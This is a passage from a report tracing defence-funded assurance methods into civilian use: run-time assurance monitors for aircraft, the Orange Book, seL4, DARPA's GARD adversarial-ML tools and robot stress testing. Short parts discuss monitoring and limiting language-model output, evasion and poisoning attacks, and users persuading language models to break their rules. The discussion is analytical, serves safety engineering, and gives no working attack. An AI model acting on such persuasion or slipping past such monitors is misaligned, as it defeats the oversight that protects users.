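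The FAA has kept other options open. It sponsored work at GE Aerospace, where Paul, Prince and colleagues applied an approach called "overarching properties" to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three manufacturers, would prefer one approval that both regulators accept. They are probably right that requiring two separate sets of evidence would discourage companies from using machine learning where it could improve safety, though a single approval would also save their employers money.

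### Where the ideas came from

The W-shaped process came out of a civil project. From July 2019 to March 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software for civil aircraft, studied a neural network that guides an aircraft to land by sight. A second project used a network that spots other aircraft, and examined how to preserve a model's performance when engineers move it onto aircraft hardware. A follow-up report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), identifies the W as an important result of the first project and describes how both projects contributed to EASA's guidance. ED-324 uses the same W and much of the same terminology.

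American industry had also started work on the problem through the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research body based in Texas. Matthew Carrico, an engineer at Collins, led its machine learning project, which produced the *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020). Bezzecchi and colleagues credit the report with documenting the gaps that the new standard has to fill. David Redman, who helped prepare the report for release, is now the document editor of ED-324, which is a more direct link to the standard than any on record from DARPA.

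Bezzecchi and colleagues also name three outside documents that the committee considered: one from a research group in Toulouse, one from the University of York, and UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles. The list includes no DARPA work. Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, knew that work at first hand and could have mentioned its influence if he thought there was any.

The strongest case for some DARPA influence concerns formal methods. EUROCAE (2025) chose Cofer and Steve Beland of Boeing to present a video on the draft's safety assessment and its use of formal methods. Kirov, in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, expects such methods to play a large role in putting machine learning on aircraft. Cofer's experience with the Boeing network must have taught him what verifiers can and can't do, and it would be odd if he didn't use that knowledge in the committee's work.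 But formal methods were part of civil avionics well before DARPA's programme, since RTCA published its supplement on them for DO-178C in 2011. The public record also doesn't show which parts of the draft Cofer wrote or changed.

ForMuLA also fits this account. EASA had already set out the objectives, in guidance that drew on the work with Daedalean. Collins used formal methods to address some of them, and engineers with DARPA experience contributed to that work. Three of the EASA staff who worked on the second Daedalean project also helped to write ForMuLA. By the test used so far, this is a partial transfer of expertise and test problems, with no documented transfer of a certification requirement.

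## Has run-time assurance moved from military to civilian aircraft?

A civil aircraft standard now covers run-time assurance, but there is no clear record of a civil approval that depends on it. In this approach, a simple, trusted monitor watches a complex controller and overrides it before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. Its best-known use is a military system that pulls F-16 fighters away from the ground and has saved at least 12 pilots. At least one engineer who worked on that system later helped design versions for smaller aircraft. The approach is attractive for neural networks because engineers may be able to prove that the monitor is safe even when they can't prove that the network is.

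### A taxiing aircraft and a fuel truck

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe an arrangement with four main parts:

- The complex controller does the job. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- The monitor tracks the aircraft's position and speed and predicts whether it is about to cross a limit.
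- The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking in a straight line, which engineers can check thoroughly.
- The switching rule determines which controller's command reaches the brakes and steering, and when the complex controller gets control back.

Suppose an aircraft taxies at 10 metres per second towards a parked fuel truck, and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

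10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres.

If the brakes take half a second to respond, the aircraft rolls another 5 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor must therefore act at least 30 metres from the truck. At 20 metres the aircraft has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor must also account for speed, since an aircraft moving twice as fast would need 110 metres.

Engineers can work this out without knowing anything about the neural network that is steering. They don't have to verify the monitor again when someone retrains the network, whereas each new version of TaxiNet needed a full set of tests. But they need to know the braking force. If a wet surface halves it, the aircraft needs 55 metres to stop, and a monitor set to act at 30 metres would act too late.

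### The smooth version

A hard switch does not intervene until the last moment, then brakes at full force. Near the limit, control can also switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out equipment and is unpleasant for passengers.

Control barrier functions tighten the restrictions gradually instead. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the aircraft is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. They then allow only commands that satisfy

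dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. This means h is allowed to fall quickly far from the limit, where α(h) is large, but not at all at the limit, where α(h) is zero.

For the taxiing aircraft, let d be the distance to the truck, v the speed and u the acceleration. Keeping the 5 metres as a fixed margin gives h = d − 5 − v²/4. If α(h) is 0.5h, the condition simplifies to u ≤ h/v − 2. For an aircraft still moving at 10 metres per second, the two methods compare as follows:

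| Distance to truck | h | Hard switch | Barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 30 | No restriction | May accelerate by up to 1 m/s² |
| 50 m | 20 | No restriction | May not accelerate |
| 40 m | 10 | No restriction | Must brake by at least 1 m/s² |
| 30 m | 0 | Full braking | Full braking, 2 m/s² |

Within these restrictions, the system usually picks the command closest to the one the complex controller issued. The ride is smoother, but the system intervenes earlier, and engineers have to choose α to balance the two. They also have to find an h for which a permitted command always exists, which Hobbs and colleagues identify as the method's main difficulty.

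### Simplex

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea of run-time assurance to Lui Sha, one of its co-authors, who pioneered it as the "Simplex architecture". The early reports on Simplex came from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in 1995 and 1996. The Department of Defense sponsors the institute, so defence money probably supported the work, but the sponsorship does not establish who paid for Simplex.

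Simplex was only partly a military idea. The title of the 1995 report refers to "industrial computing systems", and a 1998 paper applied the architecture to upgrading control software while it was running. Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers in many fields have reinvented the same approach under names such as emergency braking and safety filtering. A civilian product with a monitor and a backup may therefore not derive from Simplex or from defence work.

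### The F-16 system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. US Air Force F-16s had 34 such accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths (Fabara, 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*). The defence secretary ordered a 75% cut in military accidents, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) was part of the response. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), using decades of research.

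In Auto GCAS, the complex controller is the pilot. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

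The designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can override it or turn it off. Ranking the aims this way makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do that. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

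By autumn 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. It also reports an estimate that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. The Air Force began installing the system in September 2014. Ground collisions killed two more F-16 pilots in the last two months of that year, but the system saved two others within four months of its introduction, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. One of the two who died was on a landing approach, where the system might not have acted anyway.

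AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed's Israeli business repeated the higher figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Both pilot counts exceed the ten lives that the Air Force in 2012 expected the system to save over the rest of the F-16's service.

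Some of the difference may come from the definition of a save, since nobody can be certain whether a pilot would have recovered unaided. Auto GCAS also activated in three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed considers one of them a definite save, whereas the Air Force Safety Center counts all three, according to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022). Even so, this evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most safety practices, because investigators can examine the flight data for each case.

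So far the system has spread mainly to other military aircraft. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Israel is about to install it on its F-16s. The US Navy will begin fitting it to the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week. Adoption can stall even within the armed forces. An extended version that also prevents mid-air collisions passed flight tests in 2017, but AFRL later reported that it could not enter service without a suitable data link between aircraft.

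### NASA and smaller aircraft

The best-documented link to civil aviation is Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who co-wrote a 2011 paper on the design and testing of the F-16 system. Hobbs and colleagues cite his later work on a version for small drones, which he and his colleagues had flight-tested by 2015, and a 2017 patent on a ground collision avoidance system. Skoog also co-wrote a 2016 paper on using run-time assurance to certify autopilots under Part 23, the American airworthiness rules for small aeroplanes.

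The design had to change for these aircraft. An F-16 needs only one recovery manoeuvre because it is powerful enough to climb away from most terrain. A small aeroplane heading for a ridge may be unable to climb over it, so the adapted versions consider three or more manoeuvres. A common approach is to wait until only one of them would still work and then use it, which minimises unnecessary interventions.

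Hobbs and colleagues still described these versions as patented or experimental in 2022, and mentioned no civil certificate or sales. So the people and the design moved towards civil aviation, but there is no good evidence that a finished product followed.

Hardware and cost are likely obstacles. The Air Force could add Auto GCAS to many F-16s as a software update because those aircraft already had digital flight computers. Many small aeroplanes have mechanical controls that software can't move, so their owners would also have to buy new equipment. The estimate of $65 saved per dollar spent also depended on the price of a fighter. Airliners carry a system that detects other aircraft on a collision course, but it warns the pilots and recommends a manoeuvre without taking control.

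### ASTM F3269

In 2017, ASTM International, a civilian standards organisation, published F3269, its first standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft. The standard was based on Simplex and set out how to "safely bound" the behaviour of an aircraft whose software is too complex to verify in the usual way. The 2021 edition dropped the word "unmanned" from its title and also allows other methods, such as those that adjust a command instead of replacing it.

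The standard allows for several backup controllers, each with its own monitor. A drone might have one to avoid the ground, another to avoid other aircraft and a third to stay out of closed airspace. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they must decide what happens when two of them activate together. Skoog and two colleagues applied the 2017 edition to a design that deals with the most dangerous problem first, as a human pilot would. A drone built this way might enter closed airspace to avoid hitting a hillside, which might not be acceptable.

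There is reasonable evidence that military work influenced F3269. Hobbs and colleagues present the standard as the result of earlier work on certification, and cite the 2016 paper on small aeroplanes as an example of that work. Skoog and M. Clark were among its authors, and Clark also appears to have been lead author on a 2013 Air Force study of run-time assurance. But Hobbs and colleagues do not name the committee members who wrote F3269, so their account does not show which parts came from military work.

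They also name no civil aircraft that a regulator approved on the basis of the standard. They call run-time assurance a "near-term certification path", which is more a hope than a result. Like DO-178C, F3269 has legal force only where a regulator accepts it. On this evidence, the transfer is partial. The civil standard exists and plausibly has military origins, but no known decision to let an aircraft fly depends on it.

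### Tests on the X-62 VISTA

The X-62 VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test advanced flight software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights in September 2024 that tested Guardrails, a system based on control barrier functions. A human pilot tried to exceed altitude and g-force limits and to enter closed airspace.

Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with a backup command, in this case a level turn of up to 180 degrees:

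command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup.

The software calculates h by simulating the backup turn from the aircraft's current position and checking how close it would come to a limit. While the aircraft is inside the limits, the backup's share of control, λ, is e^(−βh), where the engineers choose β. If β is 1, the backup has a 14% share when h is 2, 37% when h is 1 and complete control when h reaches zero.

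The system completed all 14 tests. In one, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700, but the aircraft stayed between those altitudes. In another, he pulled hard enough to demand far more than the 4 g limit. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because its response was more complex than the software's model assumed. Singletary and colleagues report a "100% success rate", which includes some small violations.

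The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The researchers could have reduced this by taking more control away from the pilot, but they chose not to. Their guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft, a single point flying without wind. They rely on earlier research to argue that the guarantee also holds approximately for the real aircraft.

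As far as the researchers know, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size aeroplane. The tests are good evidence that the method can restrain a determined human pilot. No neural network was flying, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, although the method works the same way whatever produces the commands. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that develops safety software for robots, so he has a commercial interest in the results. The company could also bring this Air Force-funded research into civilian products.

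Control barrier functions, a mathematical method, moved in the opposite direction, from civilian to military use. Hobbs and colleagues trace their use in run-time assurance to a 2014 paper that applied them to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The paper's lead author, Aaron Ames, also co-authored the X-62 study, which applied the method to a military jet ten years later.

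### No safe fallback, or no reliable view

Run-time assurance works only if there is something safe to switch to. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one in flight can't, so its backup might be to circle until someone resolves the problem or the fuel runs low. Even on the ground, stopping isn't always safe, since a robotaxi that halts in the road may block an ambulance.

The monitor also needs accurate data. If an F-16's navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore added checks that disable the system when anything it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

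The problem is harder when the monitor has to detect obstacles itself. DARPA's monitors stopped the test aircraft when something obscured its camera, which is an obvious fault, but a network can also miss a truck in a clear image. If the monitor relies on the same network as the controller, it will miss the truck too. Bansal and colleagues note that safety standards prohibit the trusted part of such a system from relying on machine-learning results that nobody can verify.

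An earlier design for driverless cars, Perception Simplex, follows this rule by using laser measurements and a conventional algorithm. It is guaranteed to detect any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where x is the distance and the constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. At 30 metres, the distance at which the taxiing aircraft has to brake, the guarantee would cover obstacles at least half a metre tall, such as a crouching mechanic, but not a tow bar lying on the ground. The design can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop, so it can make the car needlessly cautious even when the neural network has made no mistake.

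Bansal and colleagues propose two changes. Before overriding the network's plan, the trusted part would send the network the limit that the plan breaks and request a new one. The trusted part could also use the network's lane markings, which should help identify the obstacles that matter, provided that lane-finding errors can't affect its obstacle detection. NASA and the National Science Foundation funded this work, so some of Simplex's development now has civilian funding.

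Language models present a more basic difficulty. Engineers can calculate h for a taxiing aircraft from its distance and speed, but nobody has a comparable formula for the harm a piece of text will do. The same paragraph about drug doses could help a nurse and endanger someone else, and any injury would happen later, where the monitor can't measure it. A developer could train a second network to score the text for danger, but that network would also be a learning-enabled component, with errors just as hard to rule out. The system could fall back on refusing to answer, but a refusal could harm a user who has just taken an overdose.

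Limits are easier to define when a model acts through other software. A short program can block any payment above $100, or any attempt to delete files outside one folder, without interpreting what the model writes. Engineers can verify a program like that, but it prevents only the kinds of harm someone thought to list.

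## Which defence-funded evaluation schemes and tools found civilian users?

Several defence-funded schemes and tools found civilian users, though often for only part of what their sponsors wanted. The Pentagon's computer security criteria of 1983 led to an international scheme for evaluating commercial products, but few manufacturers aimed for the strictest grades. A Pentagon-funded method of stress testing robots became a commercial tool, and two of the researchers behind it helped start a civilian standard for driverless vehicles. DARPA deserves less credit for two other cases, seL4 (a small piece of operating-system software with a mathematical proof) and a toolbox for testing attacks on machine learning, because both began outside its programmes.

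### The Orange Book

In the late 1960s American defence agencies wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then they had kept computers in locked vaults and run one batch of work after another. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command. Most of its flights were unclassified, but it occasionally had to classify one, and it wanted people without clearances to keep using the same mainframe. A Pentagon task force concluded that the technology of the time could not protect the classified information.

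In 1972 an Air Force panel proposed that a small piece of software called a reference monitor should check every attempt to access information. The monitor also had to protect itself and be simple enough for people to analyse completely. The Air Force started a project to build one into an existing operating system, Multics, but the funding collapsed in 1976. The Pentagon then decided to publish criteria and grade the products that manufacturers were already selling, instead of ordering special systems.

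A new centre at the National Security Agency published the criteria in August 1983, and people called them the Orange Book after their cover. NIST (1985), the US standards institute, dates the revised edition to December 1985 and lists companion books, including ones on configuration management and formal verification.

| Class | Name | Typical requirement | Example from 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | None | Any unevaluated product |
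| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users decide who may open their files | Unix |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Records of who did what; no old data left in new files | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Labels such as "Secret", which the system enforces | A modified Honeywell mainframe system |
| B2 | Structured protection | A trusted path between the user and the security software | Multics, as the Air Force used it |
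| B3 | Security domains | Protection against hidden ways of passing information | The cancelled version of Multics |
| A1 | Verified design | A formal specification of the design | SCOMP, a secure Honeywell minicomputer |

An online summary titled *The Orange Book* describes the requirements for the B and A classes. The examples come from a speech by Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director. Lipner notes that the published book left such examples out.

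The largest step is from C2 to B1. At C2, a colonel who owns a secret file can let anyone read it, but at B1 the system blocks this. It also prevents a program that has read a secret file from writing to an unclassified one, because a malicious program could otherwise copy the secret without the colonel noticing.

### Why few products went above B1

The centre expected manufacturers to start at C2, move quickly to B1 and then do the interesting work at B2 and above. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or higher. Lipner's counts for 1984 to 1998 total 76 evaluations: 33 at C1 or C2, 28 at B1 and 15 at B2 or above. These counts overstate the number of products evaluated, since some went through several times.

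The main reason was a lack of buyers. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a type of Unix, then gave it to a consulting company instead of continuing to sell it. Commercial customers had little use for secrecy labels, and government customers did not buy enough systems to make up for that.

The labels were also awkward for the military. The Naval Research Laboratory tried them in an email system and found it almost unusable, because an officer who had just read a secret message couldn't send an unclassified reply from the same session, even one that contained nothing secret. Designers could make exceptions for trusted programs, but these undermined the mathematical model that was supposed to guarantee security.

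Evaluation was slow and hard to predict. Schell had given IBM's RACF, one of the mainframe add-ons, as an example of C2, but evaluators put it in C1. People at the time thought this was because RACF didn't clear old data from new files. IBM's engineers believed that clearing it would slow the computer too much. Evaluators also demanded design documents that the book did not clearly require for C2, so manufacturers hired people to write documents their own engineers never used. In an online forum for evaluators and manufacturers, one entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

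The government eventually lowered its ambitions. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Most major manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so civilian customers received the same features without asking for them. Lipner considers it an open question whether manufacturers would have added those features without the policy.

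### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

Only American manufacturers could use the Pentagon's scheme, so other countries set up their own. Companies then had to pay for one evaluation in the United States and another in Europe. The Common Criteria, an international agreement signed in 1999, replaced the American and European schemes. When Lipner wrote, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

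Evaluations under the agreement initially still required extensive design documents and led to frequent disputes over interpretation. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products turned out to resist attack no better than others. The member countries eventually decided that examining a product's design in detail brought no benefit, and they moved to narrow lists of security features with a test for each. In 2014 the American scheme announced that evaluating a whole operating system, the Orange Book's original purpose, was not worth the cost.

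Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good because it drew researchers into work on secrecy labels and formal models that hardly anyone used. He reviewed the book before publication and later created Microsoft's programme for building security into software development, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in a different approach.

Others rate the ideas more highly. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post for the thirtieth anniversary, calls the book seminal and compares its classes to the "packages" and "profiles" of later schemes, which also group requirements for features with requirements for evidence. It concedes that the fixed groups fitted some products badly. Schaefer, who helped write the book and so isn't neutral either, describes it in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* as a distillation of what many researchers considered the soundest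 proven principles. He adds that the classes were meant for standalone computers, which helps explain why they aged badly once most computers joined networks.

These views are compatible. Independent evaluation of commercial products against public criteria spread from the Pentagon to many governments by a well-documented route. The military originally wanted strict separation of secrets on a shared machine, and that is still mostly confined to national security work.

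### seL4 and the helicopter

Drafts of the Orange Book included a class above A1, for products with a proof that extended to the source code. The published edition left this for the future. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian institute, completed such a proof for seL4.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. The proof establishes that its C code behaves as a formal specification requires. This rules out whole classes of fault in the kernel, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. But the proof assumes that the processor works as documented, and that the start-up code and a little low-level assembly code are correct. Engineers must also configure the system properly. Programs that run on top of the kernel can have as many faults as before, although the kernel can stop them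 from interfering with one another.

DARPA tested this kind of separation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Boeing put seL4 on the mission computer of an uncrewed helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird. A red team started with control of the camera software and tried to break into the rest of the system, but could not. The test was demanding because the attackers started inside the computer, but it involved only one team with limited time, so it is weaker evidence about the kernel than the proof is. It also doesn't cover attacks that avoid the kernel, such as jamming the radio.

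The source code of the seL4 kernel is public, so anyone can use it. The best-known civilian adopter is NIO, a Chinese electric car maker, which has announced a vehicle operating system based on seL4. This is weak evidence of transfer from HACMS, because a civilian institute developed the kernel and its central proof before the programme began. DARPA contributed by paying engineers to build the kernel into real vehicles and letting people attack those vehicles.

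*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace ran the company's drone mission software on the seL4 operating-system kernel. The team put the software in a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, and didn't have to change it. In a simulation that included the real processor board, several drones carried out a surveillance mission and behaved as they had in an earlier flight demonstration.

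Adopting a new kernel takes much less work when old software does not have to be rewritten. But only part of the mission software ran on seL4. Support for multiple processor cores was unfinished, so only one core was available, and two applications that did not fit on it ran in the simulator instead. The team also used a development board because it expected the flight hardware to change.

### Proof for ordinary engineers

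Cofer's work belongs to a newer DARPA programme, PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning Of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems). DARPA wants ordinary product engineers to write and maintain software with proofs, without becoming specialists. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) list the obstacles in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*: the tools work poorly on large systems, their interfaces are designed for experts, few have commercial support, and engineers have to learn a special language to state what they want to prove.

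The Collins team has tried to remove the last obstacle with a language model. The model reads a requirement in English and writes a contract, a precise statement that a computer can check. It then helps write the program, and a conventional verifier tries to prove that the program satisfies the contract. If the proof fails, the model receives the error report and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

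The test case is a standard teaching example, the thermostat of an incubator for newborn babies. One requirement might be to turn the heater on when the air is too cold. The contract for this is simple:

assume: temperature < lower limit
guarantee: heater = on

Between the lower and upper limits, the heater must stay as it was. The temperature alone doesn't determine whether it should be on or off there, so the contract also needs a variable that records the last command. The team wrote rules to teach the model such details, including one to add a memory variable whenever the English text contains "shall not be changed".

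An OpenAI coding model without the rules worked for more than 33 minutes, read about 19 million tokens (pieces of text) and failed to finish one section of the contracts. With the rules, the system produced more than 40 contracts. In another experiment, it repaired 17 initial errors in the program and completed all the proofs in under 20 minutes.

These results are promising, but the published demonstrations used version 5.1 of the model without the rules and version 5.2 with them, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model. The team also developed the rules on the incubator example itself and had not yet tried them on its next case, from the engineering company DornerWorks.

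A verifier can't tell whether a contract matches the meaning of the original English. If the model wrote "temperature > lower limit" by mistake, the verifier could prove a dangerous thermostat correct. For this reason, Tahat and colleagues want contracts that people can inspect, and an engineer still has to read them. An incubator is a civilian device, but here it is only a benchmark. DARPA paid for the work to improve national security systems.

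### GARD and attacks on machine learning

A proof about a kernel does not prevent a neural network from misclassifying an image. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme addressed deliberate attempts to cause such errors. Evasion attacks fool a network that is already trained, for example with patterned patches like those on the crates in the Army's loading yard. Poisoning attacks corrupt the examples from which the network learns. Other attacks copy a model or reveal what was in its training data.

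Researchers who invent a defence often test it badly. Suppose a network labels 95 of 100 pictures correctly, and still manages 90 when someone uses a standard attack against a new defence. That looks impressive. But if an attacker who understands the defence can change the attack slightly and bring the figure down to 10, the defence is almost worthless. DARPA (2021) reported that this kind of failure was common, and released four resources to help people find it:

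- Armory is a test platform that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defences, which Armory uses.
- APRICOT is a set of images for testing physical patches against networks that detect objects.
- Google's Self-Study repository contains defences that are known to be broken, so that people can practise finding out why.

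IBM had released the toolbox before the defence programme GARD began working on it. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the programme "made it better" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). He hoped that both the private sector and the military would use the tools. A later version of Armory, *armory-library*, is meant for general users of machine learning, who can install it with one command.

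It is much harder to find out who actually uses the tools. A public download doesn't show whether a company ran the tests before releasing a product, or what it did if the results were bad. The clearest later adopter is the Pentagon. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, IBM worked with the Pentagon's AI office on a hardened extension of the toolbox for uses such as drones and surveillance. The toolbox began as a civilian library, and the version improved with defence money was available to everyone before this special version was made for defence. GARD made the tools easy for civilians to adopt, but no public evidence shows that a civilian release decision depends on them.

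The tools are still relevant to some current models. A printed patch can fool a car's object detector and, in principle, a general-purpose model that accepts images. Users can also sometimes persuade language models to break their rules with ordinary sentences, and APRICOT's images can't test for that. GARD's advice about evaluation has probably stayed more useful than its datasets, because a developer who tests a chatbot only against last year's attacks makes the same mistake as the researcher with the 90% result.

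### Stress testing robots at Carnegie Mellon

The fourth case involves simpler faults. Philip Koopman and others at Carnegie Mellon University had developed Ballista, a tool that feeds bad values to ordinary software. It tested 30 systems, including several versions of Windows, and found 57 functions that could crash a whole operating system with one bad call. The university later used money from a Pentagon testing programme, administered by the US Army, to adapt the idea to robots as Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA).

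In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues explain why robots needed a different tool. A robot may not respond to a bad command until it has started up, and it needs a steady stream of sensor readings to keep working. ASTAA therefore lets the robot run normally, intercepts the messages between its parts and occasionally changes a value. A separate monitor checks for crashes and for violations of safety rules, such as a speed limit.

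One robot compared its speed with a limit to decide whether to slow down. The testers replaced the speed with NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Checking whether NaN is greater than any number returns "false", so the robot never detected that it was over the limit and kept accelerating. Another vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because its software recorded reverse speeds as negative and did not ignore the minus sign. For example, a vehicle reversing at 10 would pass a check for a limit of 5, because −10 is less than 5.

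The team tested 17 systems over five years, including drones, ground vehicles, industrial arms and humanoid robots. It later analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects, though some reports lacked the detail needed to classify them in every category.

| What the team examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Bugs that caused a crash or a hang | 100, about 69% |
| Bugs that one bad value in one field could trigger | 61, about 42% |
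| Bugs that appeared only with suitable messages before or after the bad value | 74 of the 133 classified |
| Bugs preventable by rejecting impossible values | 58 |
| Bugs preventable by checking that values agree with one another | 40 |
| Bugs that neither check would have prevented | 14 |

Most of these faults were therefore easy to trigger and prevent. But the share of crashes was high partly because some systems came with no safety rules for the testers to check against. In one system that did have them, 64% of the bugs broke a safety rule without causing a crash or hang.

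Developers did not always welcome the findings. The team warned one group that a bad value could send a robot's arm into its own base, but the developers dismissed the case as implausible. They fixed the fault after triggering it by accident a few weeks later and badly damaging an expensive tool on the end of the arm.

Hutchison and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They didn't compare ASTAA with other methods, so the counts don't show how many of the bugs ordinary testing would have found. Most of the systems were prototypes, and more mature products might do better. The bugs also came mainly from conventional programming, so they provide little information about errors in neural networks.

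### Did this lead to UL 4600?

The people and company behind the stress testing helped bring about UL 4600, the autonomous vehicle standard, but there is no sign that the testing method did. Michael Wagner, who worked on ASTAA, co-founded Edge Case Research in Pittsburgh, and Koopman became its chief technology officer. Nootbaar's *How To Find A Computer Bug In Self-Driving Car Software* traces the company to research on defence projects at Carnegie Mellon. In early 2017 the company had about 20 clients, most of them small local start-ups.

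The testing tool, ASTAA, also went from a defence contract to a company with civilian customers. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, names Switchboard, an Edge Case product, as its commercial version. Defence money may have helped here too, since Inknowvation's *Edge Case Research LLC* lists a Pentagon small-business award of $1,149,621 in 2015 for stress testing in simulation. The tool's route to the company is well documented, but it is less clear how much the civilian customers relied on it, because no public record shows a bad result delaying a product.

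In the same talk, Koopman explained why road testing can't replace a search for rare problems. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 equally likely kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing will reveal each about ten times, and engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000, the same testing will reveal about 1% of them, and after engineers fix those, the car will still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

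The standard began at an April 2018 event held by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety organisation, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, a UL manager approached Wagner about writing a standard after he gave a talk there. Koopman became its lead technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts from carmakers, insurers, government and elsewhere approved the standard, and UL published it in April 2020.

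Unlike ASTAA, UL 4600 sets out what a company's safety case, its structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, must consider. The first edition had 281 pages, mostly lists of things engineers might forget, from lightning strikes to pieces of black tyre tread on a freshly paved black road. Underwriters Laboratories says the standard contains no pass or fail criteria for safety and doesn't cover road testing. Koopman's years of watching developers overlook bad inputs may well have shaped those lists, but he also brought civilian experience. He told Jama Software, in *Expert Perspectives*, that DARPA had funded his work on software robustness, and that he entered vehicle safety in the mid-1990s through a highway automation project run by the federal highway agency.

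Companies that follow ANSI/UL 4600 check their own compliance and must also have an independent assessor. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman's unofficial guide, explains that the assessor can come from inside the company. Companies don't have to announce that they follow the standard, so its users are hard to count. Edge Case now sells to both commercial and defence customers. When it launched Guardian, a product for tracking risks in autonomous systems, it had six customer agreements across the two markets, according to Help Net Security's *Edge Case launches Guardian, an AI platform for tracking risk*.

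## Do AI red teaming and safety cases come from defence practice?

AI red teaming has military origins, although much of it reached AI companies through civilian computer security. Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry, and the armed forces adopted them later. AI companies now use both terms, but Khlaaf and West argue that the companies have dropped most of the engineering behind them.

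### Playing the Soviet Union

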